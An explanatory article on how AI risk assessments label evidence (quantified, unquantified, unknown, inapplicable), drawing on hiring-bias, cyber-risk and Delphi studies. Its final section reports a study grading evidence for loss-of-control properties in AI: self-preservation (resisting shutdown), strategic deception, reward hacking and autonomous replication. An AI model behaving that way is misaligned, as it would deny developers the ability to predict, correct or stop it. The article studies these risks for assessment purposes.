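# Grading the evidence in AI risk assessments: numbers, findings without numbers, gaps and inapplicable questions

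## The four kinds of observation in an AI risk assessment

An AI risk assessment is a structured study of the harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Developers write these assessments before releasing a model, and companies and public bodies write them before using one. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 (a 2025 law on the most capable models) and the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI Safety Summit all call for them in some form. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of these texts gives much detail about method. Experts do not yet agree on the best available method.

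*Likelihood* is the probability of a harm, or its frequency, over a stated period or number of uses. *Severity* is how bad the harm is when it happens, including how many people it affects, what they lose and whether it is reversible. An assessment needs both. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked at 21 metrics that researchers use to test hiring software for bias, and found that 20 of them measure only the size of the unfairness, not the chance that it occurs. Such scores may be good research, but a risk estimate also needs the likelihood.

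An assessor answers the question "how risky is this system?" by splitting it into narrower questions and recording an answer to each. An *observation* is one of these answers, together with the evidence for it. An *aggregate estimate* is a single figure or rating that combines several observations, such as an expected yearly loss or an overall verdict of "medium risk".

Whether a question has a numerical answer depends heavily on its wording. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which countable harm the analyst is looking for, and over what period. "Are chatbots dangerous for suicidal users?" has no numerical answer, but the paper's version has one, even if nobody knows it: among conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal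 thoughts or self-harm, in how many per calendar year does the chatbot encourage those thoughts or fail to discourage them?

### Tests, incident records and expert judgement

Evidence on AI risk usually comes from three sources, and Jackson and colleagues describe the weaknesses of each. One source is tests, which include benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a score at the end) and simulations of an attack or an accident. Tests are good at showing that a capability exists, but poor at showing how likely anyone is to use it or what would happen if they did. The experts at the workshop behind the paper also worried that models reach the top of the scale, recognise that they are being tested, or game the test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science whose advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations,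 uses the term "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that test results before release do not reliably predict what a system does in the world.

Incident records are reports of harms and near misses, gathered in public collections such as the AI Incident Database. *RiskLens* (2026) treats them as a complement to tests because they concern systems that people actually use. However, Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given use ends in harm, so an increase in any of these raises the count.

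The third source is expert judgement, which has long been used in fields such as nuclear safety. Collecting it properly is slow and expensive, and it is subject to cognitive biases. It also depends on the other two sources, because experts struggle to give an informed figure without some data to calibrate on.

### Three questions, four labels

An assessment will therefore contain answers of very different kinds, and a reader needs to know which kind each one is. Three questions, asked in this order, sort them:

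1. Does the question apply to this system? If it does not, and the assessor can state a reason that others can check, the observation is *not applicable*.
2. Is there adequate evidence? If the evidence is absent or too weak to answer the question, the observation is *unknown*.
3. Does the evidence support a number with a unit, a denominator (the population or period that the number refers to) and a stated uncertainty? If it does, the observation is *quantified*. If it shows that the harm or weakness exists but not its size or frequency, the observation is *evidenced but unquantified*.

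No published standard appears to use exactly these four labels. The scheme combines distinctions from separate sources. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) separates assessments that compute well-defined metrics from those that cannot meaningfully be reduced to numbers. Mengesha and colleagues count a refusal to estimate as a valid finding. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a not yet empirically validated method for evaluating deployed AI systems, includes "unresolved" and "not applicable" as two of the four statuses a claim can have.

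An assessor who looks for evidence before checking whether a question applies will find none for an inapplicable question, and will record a gap where there is nothing to find out. In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for deciding which AI projects to fund, a related check comes before the look at design. That check is about whether the evidence applies to the proposed use, which is easy to confuse with whether the question applies. Suppose a hospital wants to use a diagnostic model on children but has test results only from adults. The question of the model's error rate in children applies, but the hospital has no adequate evidence on it, so the entry is unknown.

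### What a reader may conclude from each label

A study of résumé screening provides an example of a quantified observation. Wilson and colleagues re-analysed data that Wilson and Caliskan had published in 2024, from an experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified candidates whose names signalled different races and genders. For a model called GritLM, they compared white men with Black men among the top 50 candidates. They counted a ranking as discriminatory if one group's selection rate was less than 80% of the other's, a rule of thumb that comes from legal precedent. This happened in 55.41% of screening scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval of 54.11% to 56.70%, which they calculated by resampling the data 5,000 times. A reader may conclude that this model, on these résumés and by this rule, discriminates in more than half of such scenarios. The experiment did not include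 employers, so it does not show how often those who use the model turn down Black applicants.

A test with no failures supports a *bound* on the failure rate, i.e. a limit that the rate does not exceed at a stated level of confidence. It does not estimate the rate or show that it is zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Srivastava calculates that 29 clean trials put the rate below 10%, 299 below 1% and 2,995 below 0.1%, assuming that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The accurate entry after 29 clean trials is therefore "below 10%, with 95% confidence".

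Scams are a standard example of a harm that is "evidenced but unquantified". According to Bengio and colleagues, criminals' use of AI to produce material for fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. Victims often do not report them. A reader can conclude from the label that the harm is real and that planning for it is not premature, but not that it is rare or widespread. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly says that public institutions should neither dismiss a harm because the datasets are incomplete nor claim more certainty than the data allow.

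Research on cyberattacks shows how one topic can yield observations with different labels. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, find strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. They leave open whether AI has raised the overall scale and severity of attacks, because cause and effect are hard to establish. The answer to "do attackers use AI?" is therefore evidenced, while the answer to "has AI made attacks worse overall?" is unknown. A few months later, Mengesha and colleagues had a similar problem with trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams. They had no usable figure for exposure, because attackers do not declare what they attempt and failed attacks go unreported, so they labelled both cases unclassifiable.

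An unknown means only that the question applies and that nobody has answered it adequately. It is not evidence of safety or danger. Under Srivastava's rules, unresolved is "not synonymous with safe", which excludes the common mistake of treating missing data as an absence of harm.

Some questions on a standard list do not apply to the system being assessed. For example, a chatbot that only tells customers a shop's opening hours cannot issue refunds, so an assessor does not need to ask how often it issues refunds above its limit. Anyone can confirm this from the list of tools the chatbot has access to. The reader may leave the question out of the assessment as long as that list stays the same, but may not count it as a test the chatbot has passed. Most cases are less clear. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) warns that perfect certainty about whether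 a risk applies to a system is unlikely, since every risk on a long list would need someone who knows that risk well. Labelling a question inapplicable therefore requires a reason that others can check, and formal rules can make this requirement stricter.

### The label does not rank severity or quality

The four labels describe the evidence for a risk, not its severity, so a quantified risk is not necessarily more serious than an unknown one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates evidence and severity separately for each type of risk. For catastrophic and existential risks, it finds limited real-world exposure, with evidence that comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments. Under severity, it lists the actual harms from these risks as only emerging and the potential consequences as severe. Ranking risks by how well they are measured would put these near the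 bottom, regardless of how much damage they could do.

The labels are not marks for good work either, as the chatbot question from earlier shows. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They started from OpenAI's statement that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then assumed that the users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT's, and that other companies' models respond well or badly in the same proportions. The result has a unit, a population, a period and a rough uncertainty (a factor of two either way), so it passes all three questions and counts as quantified. But it relies on a good deal of extrapolation from one company's figures, and Mengesha and colleagues rate their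 own confidence no higher than medium. The AI Incident Database held two matching cases for 2024, which is a valid lower bound but gives almost no information about the total. There is no number for AI-assisted scams, although the evidence that they exist is surely firmer than the evidence for 4 million conversations.

Even a careful figure can depend on a choice that its error bars do not cover. When Wilson and colleagues replaced the 80% rule with a threshold based on statistical significance (20 candidates from one group against 30 from the other), the share of discriminatory scenarios in the same data fell from 55.41% to 20.72%. The drop was almost 35 percentage points, while the original confidence interval was less than three points wide. The choice of threshold would fall under what Piorkowski and colleagues call validity, which is whether a metric measures what the assessor cares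 about, and further sampling cannot settle it.

Wilson and colleagues also distinguish the strength of the knowledge behind a risk estimate from the quality of the assessment. An assessor with poor data who uses sound methods and states every assumption may do better work than one with plentiful data who hides them, and an honest "unknown" can be the best entry. Many published numbers do not qualify as "quantified" as they stand. Of the 28 sets of results in the hiring studies that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 21 gave point estimates with no measure of variability. An entry based on such a result is evidenced but unquantified until someone supplies the uncertainty, and re-analysing the existing data may be enough to do that.

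### What a scale from 1 to 5 hides

Many risk registers use a single scale instead. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) requires teams to score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Where an impact can't be quantified, teams consult experts and stakeholders and still assign a sensible score. A 3 for likelihood means a probability between 20% and 50%, but a reader can't tell whether it came from a measured rate, a well-documented harm of unknown frequency, or a team that had no evidence and picked the middle. Inapplicable questions have no proper place on the scale, and a team that enters 1 for them makes them look like risks that somebody measured and found to be rare. The scores also hide uncertainty. If the two résumé figures are read as likelihoods, 55.41% scores a 4 and 20.72% scores a 3, although the confidence interval for the second extends into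 the band for a 2. The scores also don't show that both figures came from the same data. Multiplying likelihood by impact carries these problems into the total, where they are much harder to spot.

### Three views on numbers

Few people object to a number where measurement supports one, but they disagree about entries that are unknown, or evidenced but unquantified. Some want a number for every risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts supply a best guess and a confidence interval for each parameter of a risk model, so ignorance appears as a wide interval rather than a blank. Others would keep the number and add an *evidence grade*, a rating of how well the evidence supports the claim, separate from how likely or severe the harm is. Wilson and colleagues recommend something close to this, reporting probabilities together with a judgement of the strength of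 the knowledge behind them. More sceptical assessors withhold any single probability where evidence is thin. Mengesha and colleagues abstain when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude or when experts cannot agree. After a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed using quantitative risk tiers where they work and systematic qualitative modelling where they fail.

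## The case for putting a number on every risk

A company that releases an AI model has accepted the remaining risk, whether or not anyone has written down its size. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would reliably stop an attack that does $1 billion of damage. On cost alone, leaving the safeguard out makes sense only if the attack has less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year. A company that leaves it out is acting as if the chance were below 1%, even if its risk register lists the attack only as "unlikely". People who want a number for every risk argue that the company should state the figure so that others can challenge it.

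Advocates of putting a number on every risk object mainly to how AI developers manage risk now. A typical safety framework sets a capability threshold, such as a score on a hacking test, and lists the safeguards that the developer will add once a model crosses it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that nobody in this process estimates the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. That is about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Engineers can test a design against a numerical limit like this, which they could not do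 if the rule only required the aircraft to be "very safe".

A numerical prediction is also easier to prove wrong than a verbal one. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold, and the yearly damage figures then stay flat, the analysts know they have to review the model. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage fits almost any outcome, so the people who made it learn little from what happens.

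Words can also hide disagreement. Two experts may both call an attack "likely" without noticing that one means 55% and the other 95%. When nine cybersecurity experts gave Murray and colleagues numerical estimates, their disagreements were visible. They were much further apart on quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than on probabilities. Part of this gap may come from the scale, since a probability can't exceed 1 and the number of attackers has no such limit. Even so, the numbers show which estimates need more work.

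### From a scenario to a distribution

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which a team at SaferAI published in December 2025, describes six steps for producing such numbers. Murray and colleagues, some of whom were on that team, applied the steps to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a moderately skilled criminal group breaks into a small business through a flaw in an internet-facing application, steals and encrypts the firm's data, and demands a ransom.

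The analysts first choose which scenarios to model. They list combinations of attacker type, target and method (560 in the methodology's example) and keep those that are realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI. They judge which ones qualify, with advice from cybersecurity experts. This selection favours attacks that have happened before, and the SaferAI team acknowledges that it could miss new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks on its own behalf.

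They then break each scenario into factors that somebody could plausibly estimate:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI increased each of these four factors by half, the total would rise about fivefold, to $101 million, because the increases multiply. The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step of an attack, which include getting into the network, running code there and several further steps. Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous one succeeded.

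The third step is to estimate the baseline, i.e. the risk when attackers get no real help from AI. The analysts start from historical data and case studies, but the data are poor because attackers publish little, victims often keep attacks quiet, and different sources give very different values for the same statistic. An expert therefore reviews each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the SaferAI team sent one of them twelve probabilities with the reasons for each, having falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons. He objected to all three. The test was very small, but it suggests that he was not just approving whatever he received.

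Next, the analysts need evidence of what AI models can do. They use benchmarks because these are cheap to run and let them compare models. Murray and colleagues chose two: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from schemes that pay people to find security flaws.

At this point the analysts know that models can solve certain hacking tasks, and they have a figure for the damage without AI but not for the damage that AI adds. The claim that AI helps ransomware groups therefore still has evidence but no number. In the fifth step, the analysts quantify it through *expert elicitation*, the structured collection of estimates from people who know the field. The experts imagine a model that can solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty, then estimate each factor for attackers with full access to it. For each estimate they give a best guess,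 the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability. They did this twice, and between the rounds superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) led a discussion. This is a modified version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts make estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

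A benchmark score contains no information about how many more groups will attempt ransomware or how much larger their demands will be, so these nine people convert the finding into a number using their general knowledge of how attackers behave. They did this for only one of the nine scenarios, because the process takes weeks or months. For the other eight, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts and estimate AI's effect. One human expert then looked through the results for implausible values.

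Of the nine scenarios, phishing had the largest increase in risk with the best AI systems of autumn 2025, but its link to the benchmarks is weak. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people), which is central to phishing. Murray and colleagues assumed that performance on the hacking tasks gives some indication of this ability too. The phishing figure therefore depends on a language model's estimate of what performance on hacking tasks implies about writing persuasive emails. The figure may well be roughly right, since AI is clearly good at writing emails, but the benchmark results provide little evidence for it.

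In the sixth step, a computer combines the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*, which means repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The analysts first fit a curve to each expert's best guess and range for each factor. In every run, the program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run preserves the connections between that person's views, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces runs in which every value is pessimistic. The results form a distribution over total risk, which lets an analyst make statements such as "there is a 10% chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year".

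The spread of this distribution reflects how unsure the experts are about the average level of damage, not how much damage varies from year to year, so a terrible year could fall well outside it. The SaferAI team accepts that its method probably underestimates the total where rare, enormous losses make up much of the risk, and recommends modelling those losses separately.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. It fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for this. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. A long upper tail pulls an average up, so trimming the tail lowers the estimated risk even if the best guess stays the same. Some of the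 apparent drop is therefore probably an artefact of how a language model expresses uncertainty.

For the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so three factors that are each 70% lower give a product that is 97% lower. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them so that others could criticize particular values, which is consistent with their argument for using numbers.

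### Bands in place of exact probabilities

Some who want a number for every risk would accept a rough one. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent in the Apollo space programme and which nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core. The technique traces the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. Analysts of a power grid can combine the known failure rates of transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour may change with further training. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

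Some conclude that assessors should not try to give precise probabilities for novel or very rare events. The assessor instead picks a band for likelihood and another for severity, each covering about an order of magnitude. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes likelihood bands with defined odds, severity levels that run from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a ten-level matrix that combines the two. To estimate the likelihood, the assessor multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if it is misused.

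A band is easier to defend than a point estimate, because someone with no grounds for preferring 0.4% to 0.7% may still have good grounds for "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100". But multiplying probabilities also multiplies their imprecision. If an assessor can only place each of the three chances between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. That range is too wide for Mengesha and colleagues, who would abstain. An assessor who follows Wisakanto and colleagues still chooses a band, but needs some further reason to choose a narrow one.

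The written record matters as much as the band assigned to a risk. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to document the evidence behind each estimate, the assumptions it depends on and the reasoning that connects them. The evidence can be theoretical, such as an analysis of how a system might gain access to private data, or empirical, such as tests of whether it succeeds or experience with comparable systems already in use. Their workbook turns the estimates into a report card, which is supposed to go to the decision-maker along with documents that explain the ratings.

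Recording assumptions is especially useful for AI because the systems and their surroundings change so quickly. If an assessor rated a risk as very unlikely and recorded the assumption that the model had no internet access, a later reader can see that the rating stopped applying once someone connected it. Without that record, the reader could think the rating still applied. The framework also allows for risks that nobody has thought of by leaving an ample buffer in the assessed risk, so even these are quantified.

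### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to compare AI risks numerically. This Delphi study, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 risk domains, from privacy loss to weapons. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. After each round, participants saw the spread of responses and the anonymous reasons behind them, and could then change their answers.

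Experts rated severity only for domains in which they claimed expertise, so each figure draws on 34 to 163 experts. For each domain, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. An expert who put 20 points on "catastrophic" gave it a 20% probability. The experts did this once for a "business as usual" world, in which companies and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for a world in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

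A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of such an outcome was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. Among the five domains with the most severe expected harm, dangerous AI capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With pragmatic efforts, both fell to about 12%. Five domains stayed above 10% in that scenario, and none of the 24 fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it is that at least one of these catastrophes happens, and the separate figures are not enough to calculate that probability.

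The figures are useful for comparing domains, which was the study's purpose, but they are harder to interpret individually. A loss of $100 billion and the end of democracy both count as catastrophic, so two experts who agree on 20% may have very different events in mind. The financial scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. During pilot testing, the researchers raised the lower limit for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they left the upper limit for "severe" at $10 billion.

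The count of 18 could easily change for a similar reason. Saeri and colleagues call the 10% line a reference level and warn that small changes to the definitions could move domains across it. False information, one of the 18, has an average of 12.8% with a confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes values below the line. Saeri and colleagues also describe all these probabilities as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a track record, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone should give single probabilities for events like these.

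### Can a reader tell a guess from a measurement?

The main weakness of putting a number on every risk is that guesses and measured rates then look the same. GritLM's rate of discrimination in the résumé study is a percentage with a 95% confidence interval, and so is the Delphi panel's 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%). Both intervals come from resampling, but Wilson and colleagues resampled the results of an experiment, while the Delphi interval is based on a set of opinions. It reflects how far the average opinion might move with a different group of similar experts. Asking ten times as many experts would shrink the interval to about a third of its width without adding any knowledge about the risk.

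The distinction between expert judgment and fact can disappear within a single web page. A heading in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for a general audience, states that 18 of 24 domains "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The sentence underneath includes the words "experts judged", but someone who quotes only the heading presents a belief as a fact. The summary also notes that most established risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". That comparison may be a good reason to act, but the probability in it is still an average of opinions.

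Defenders of numbers reply that an honest guess comes with a wide distribution. This is partly true of the ransomware study. The human experts' distributions developed longer tails as they moved from existing AI to capabilities that nobody had seen yet, as they should when people know less. However, some experts were better at expressing uncertainty than others. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group average, as they should if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match, the nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38. The simulated experts were less uncertain than the humans overall, especially about the most capable AI.

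Readers also can't rely on an interval's width to tell whether an estimate came from data or from someone's judgment. A measured rate can have a wide interval, for instance when a test had only 29 trials, and an overconfident expert can give a narrow one. The width indicates how uncertain the estimate is, or at least how uncertain its source claims to be.

The written reasons do show that, so this half of the reply is stronger. Murray and colleagues could explain the odd drop in espionage risk because they had the simulated experts' reasoning as well as their numbers. Written reasoning was similarly useful in an earlier workshop on the same method with human experts, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). Its two groups gave different estimates, and the record of their discussions showed that each group had settled on its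 own line of reasoning, which an average of the two estimates would have hidden. But written reasons help only those who read them, and they are rarely included when a figure is copied into a headline or a spreadsheet.

A track record would help more than either, because a guess that has repeatedly come true deserves some of the trust given to a measurement. The SaferAI team hopes to register predictions before experiments that compare how people perform with and without AI. It also predicts that once models can solve everything in BountyBench, the number of ransomware attacks per criminal group, counting only attacks that both steal and encrypt data, should rise enough for security firms to see it in their records. Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because AI models and criminal behaviour are both changing. As of December 2025, the team was still looking for suitable real-world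 results to test its numbers against.

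## The case for grading the evidence beside the number

A forecaster can give a 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads and a 50% chance that criminals will use a new AI model for a large fraud next year. Long experience with coins supports the first figure, but the second may only mean that the forecaster has no idea. Some risk analysts therefore want every answer in an assessment to include both the likelihood of the harm and a grade for the evidence. If the evidence can't support a number, they would publish the grade alone.

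The grade affects what a decision-maker should do next. If solid tests show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers 5% of the time, the company has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, but if the 5% is a guess, it may be better to run tests first. Wilson and colleagues say that judging the knowledge behind an estimate mainly helps people outside the assessment team, who have to decide whether to gather more data, go ahead with a plan or change it.

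### Separate scales in climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has used such a system for years. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales. The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The confidence scale has five steps from "very low" to "very high" and no percentages. Authors choose a step for each finding by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high.

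Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to interpret confidence as a probability and not to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. An author who knew as little as the fraud forecaster would report limited evidence instead of 50%.

Most findings carry only one of the two ratings. Which one depends on how much the authors know about the quantity in question:

| What the authors know | What they report |
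|---|---|
| The processes behind it are poorly understood or impossible to measure | Ratings of evidence and agreement only |
| Its direction, but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| A probability | The probability |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution |

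An IPCC report may give a probability without a confidence level only if confidence is high or very high, so readers can take a probability given alone to have at least high confidence. AI risk assessments have no such convention. The IPCC's rules would also let an entry on AI-assisted scams state with high confidence that criminals use AI for fraud, without giving a figure for the damage.

Two further rules would transfer well to AI. If one finding depends on another, authors should grade the cause and the effect separately. An assessor could then report high confidence that a model which copied itself to outside servers would be hard to shut down, but low confidence that any current model can copy itself this way. A single grade would hide that difference. Authors should also include low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern and explain why they include them, which limits speculation.

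Even specialists need instructions like these to use the scales consistently. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), a comparison of the old and new approaches, one working group relied mostly on likelihood in the previous round of reports, while another mixed likelihood with confidence.

Medicine has a similar system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, separately from the size of a treatment's effect. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and drops if, for example, the trials contradict one another. The European Food Safety Authority asks its assessors to quantify the combined effect of as many uncertainties as they can and to list the rest. Under Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on the costs and benefits of regulations, US agencies should describe important effects that they can't express in money or numbers. This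 instruction is in both the 2003 version and its 2023 replacement, and President Trump ordered the return of the 2003 version in January 2025. A list of omissions is less informative than a grade, but it shows readers that the total is incomplete.

### Strength of knowledge

Risk scientists call the quality of the evidence behind an estimate its *strength of knowledge*. Wilson and colleagues use criteria that Flage and Aven published in 2009. Knowledge is strong if four conditions all hold: the phenomena are well understood and the models predict them accurately, there is plenty of reliable data, the assumptions are very reasonable, and experts broadly agree. It is weak if even one of these fails badly, for instance if the data are unreliable or the assumptions are strong simplifications. Anything in between is moderate. (Anyone copying the table from the appendix should know that it labels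 the bottom row "strong", evidently a misprint for "weak".)

In the résumé-screening experiment, a different definition of discrimination moved the result far outside its confidence interval, which shows why the grade is useful. Wilson and colleagues explain this with two kinds of uncertainty. *Stochastic uncertainty* is chance variation between similar samples, which the confidence interval covers. *Epistemic uncertainty* is a lack of knowledge about the world, including which definition of discrimination is right. In their initial look at 22 studies of hiring tools, they found none that expressed epistemic uncertainty formally.

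Wilson and colleagues suggest combining the results from both definitions to say that the chance of harm is between 19.67% and 56.70%. The decimals make this range look more exact than it is. It covers only two thresholds for one measure of fairness, and a third threshold or a different measure could give a figure outside it. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could work through every combination, so they also grade the evidence. The grade is "weak" because the experiment greatly simplified which models employers use, how much real résumés vary, and whether a human reviews the ranking.

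They also propose an "AI Risk Report Card" that presents these results to non-specialists. It has separate boxes for the severity of the harm (moderate), stochastic uncertainty (minimal) and epistemic uncertainty (high). The overall verdict at the bottom is "very high risk", and the stated reason is "moderate harm and high uncertainty". This fits poorly with the criteria in the paper's appendix, where a very high risk requires potentially extreme consequences, and moderate consequences with weak knowledge are an example of a moderate risk. One could defend the verdict by pointing out that some individual rankings were almost as unfair as the scale allows, but that reason is not on the card.

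Under either reading, weak evidence can push the risk rating up. Someone who sees only the verdict can't tell a dangerous system from a poorly understood one, which is the distinction a separate grade should preserve. The boxes above the verdict are more useful than the verdict. Wilson and colleagues describe the card as an initial proposal and have not tested whether it helps readers.

### Nineteen studies on loss of control

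*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence for a risk whose rate nobody has measured. It defines loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess. Most of the relevant experiments do not discuss probabilities, and Uuk and colleagues thought judging the quality of the evidence was more feasible than defending an exact figure.

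They started from published accounts of how loss of control could happen and extracted eight properties that would contribute to it:

- *agency*, the ability to plan and act independently
- *autonomous replication*, making and maintaining copies of itself
- *goal misgeneralisation*, pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere
- *persuasion*, changing people's minds
- *reward hacking*, exploiting flaws in the reward that developers use to train the system
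- *self-preservation*, resisting shutdown
- *situational awareness*, knowing facts about itself and its circumstances and acting on them
- *strategic deception*, creating false beliefs in order to achieve something

They then selected 19 studies, several of which cover more than one property, giving 25 study-property pairs. Three of the paper's authors independently rated each pair on three kinds of validity. *Construct validity* is whether the experiment measures the property at all, e.g. real deception rather than obedience to a prompt. *Content validity* is whether it covers the whole property or only part of it. *External validity* is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They scored each kind as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote.

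Fixed rules turn the three scores into a grade for the study. If any score is "insufficient", the study's evidence is "speculative". If none is "insufficient" and at least two are "reasonable", the property is "highly plausible" when the study found evidence for it and "highly implausible" when it found evidence against it. In all other cases, the property is "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible" on the same basis.

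More rules combine the studies on each property. The property is "highly plausible" only if at least one study earns that grade and no study graded above "speculative" contradicts it. It is "weakly plausible" if the best evidence is weak and mostly positive. The same rules apply in reverse to "implausible". The property is "speculative" if all the studies are speculative or if they conflict in roughly equal numbers.

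Uuk and colleagues also estimated how the verdicts would change if the raters had been stricter or more lenient:

| Property | Studies for / against | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
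| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

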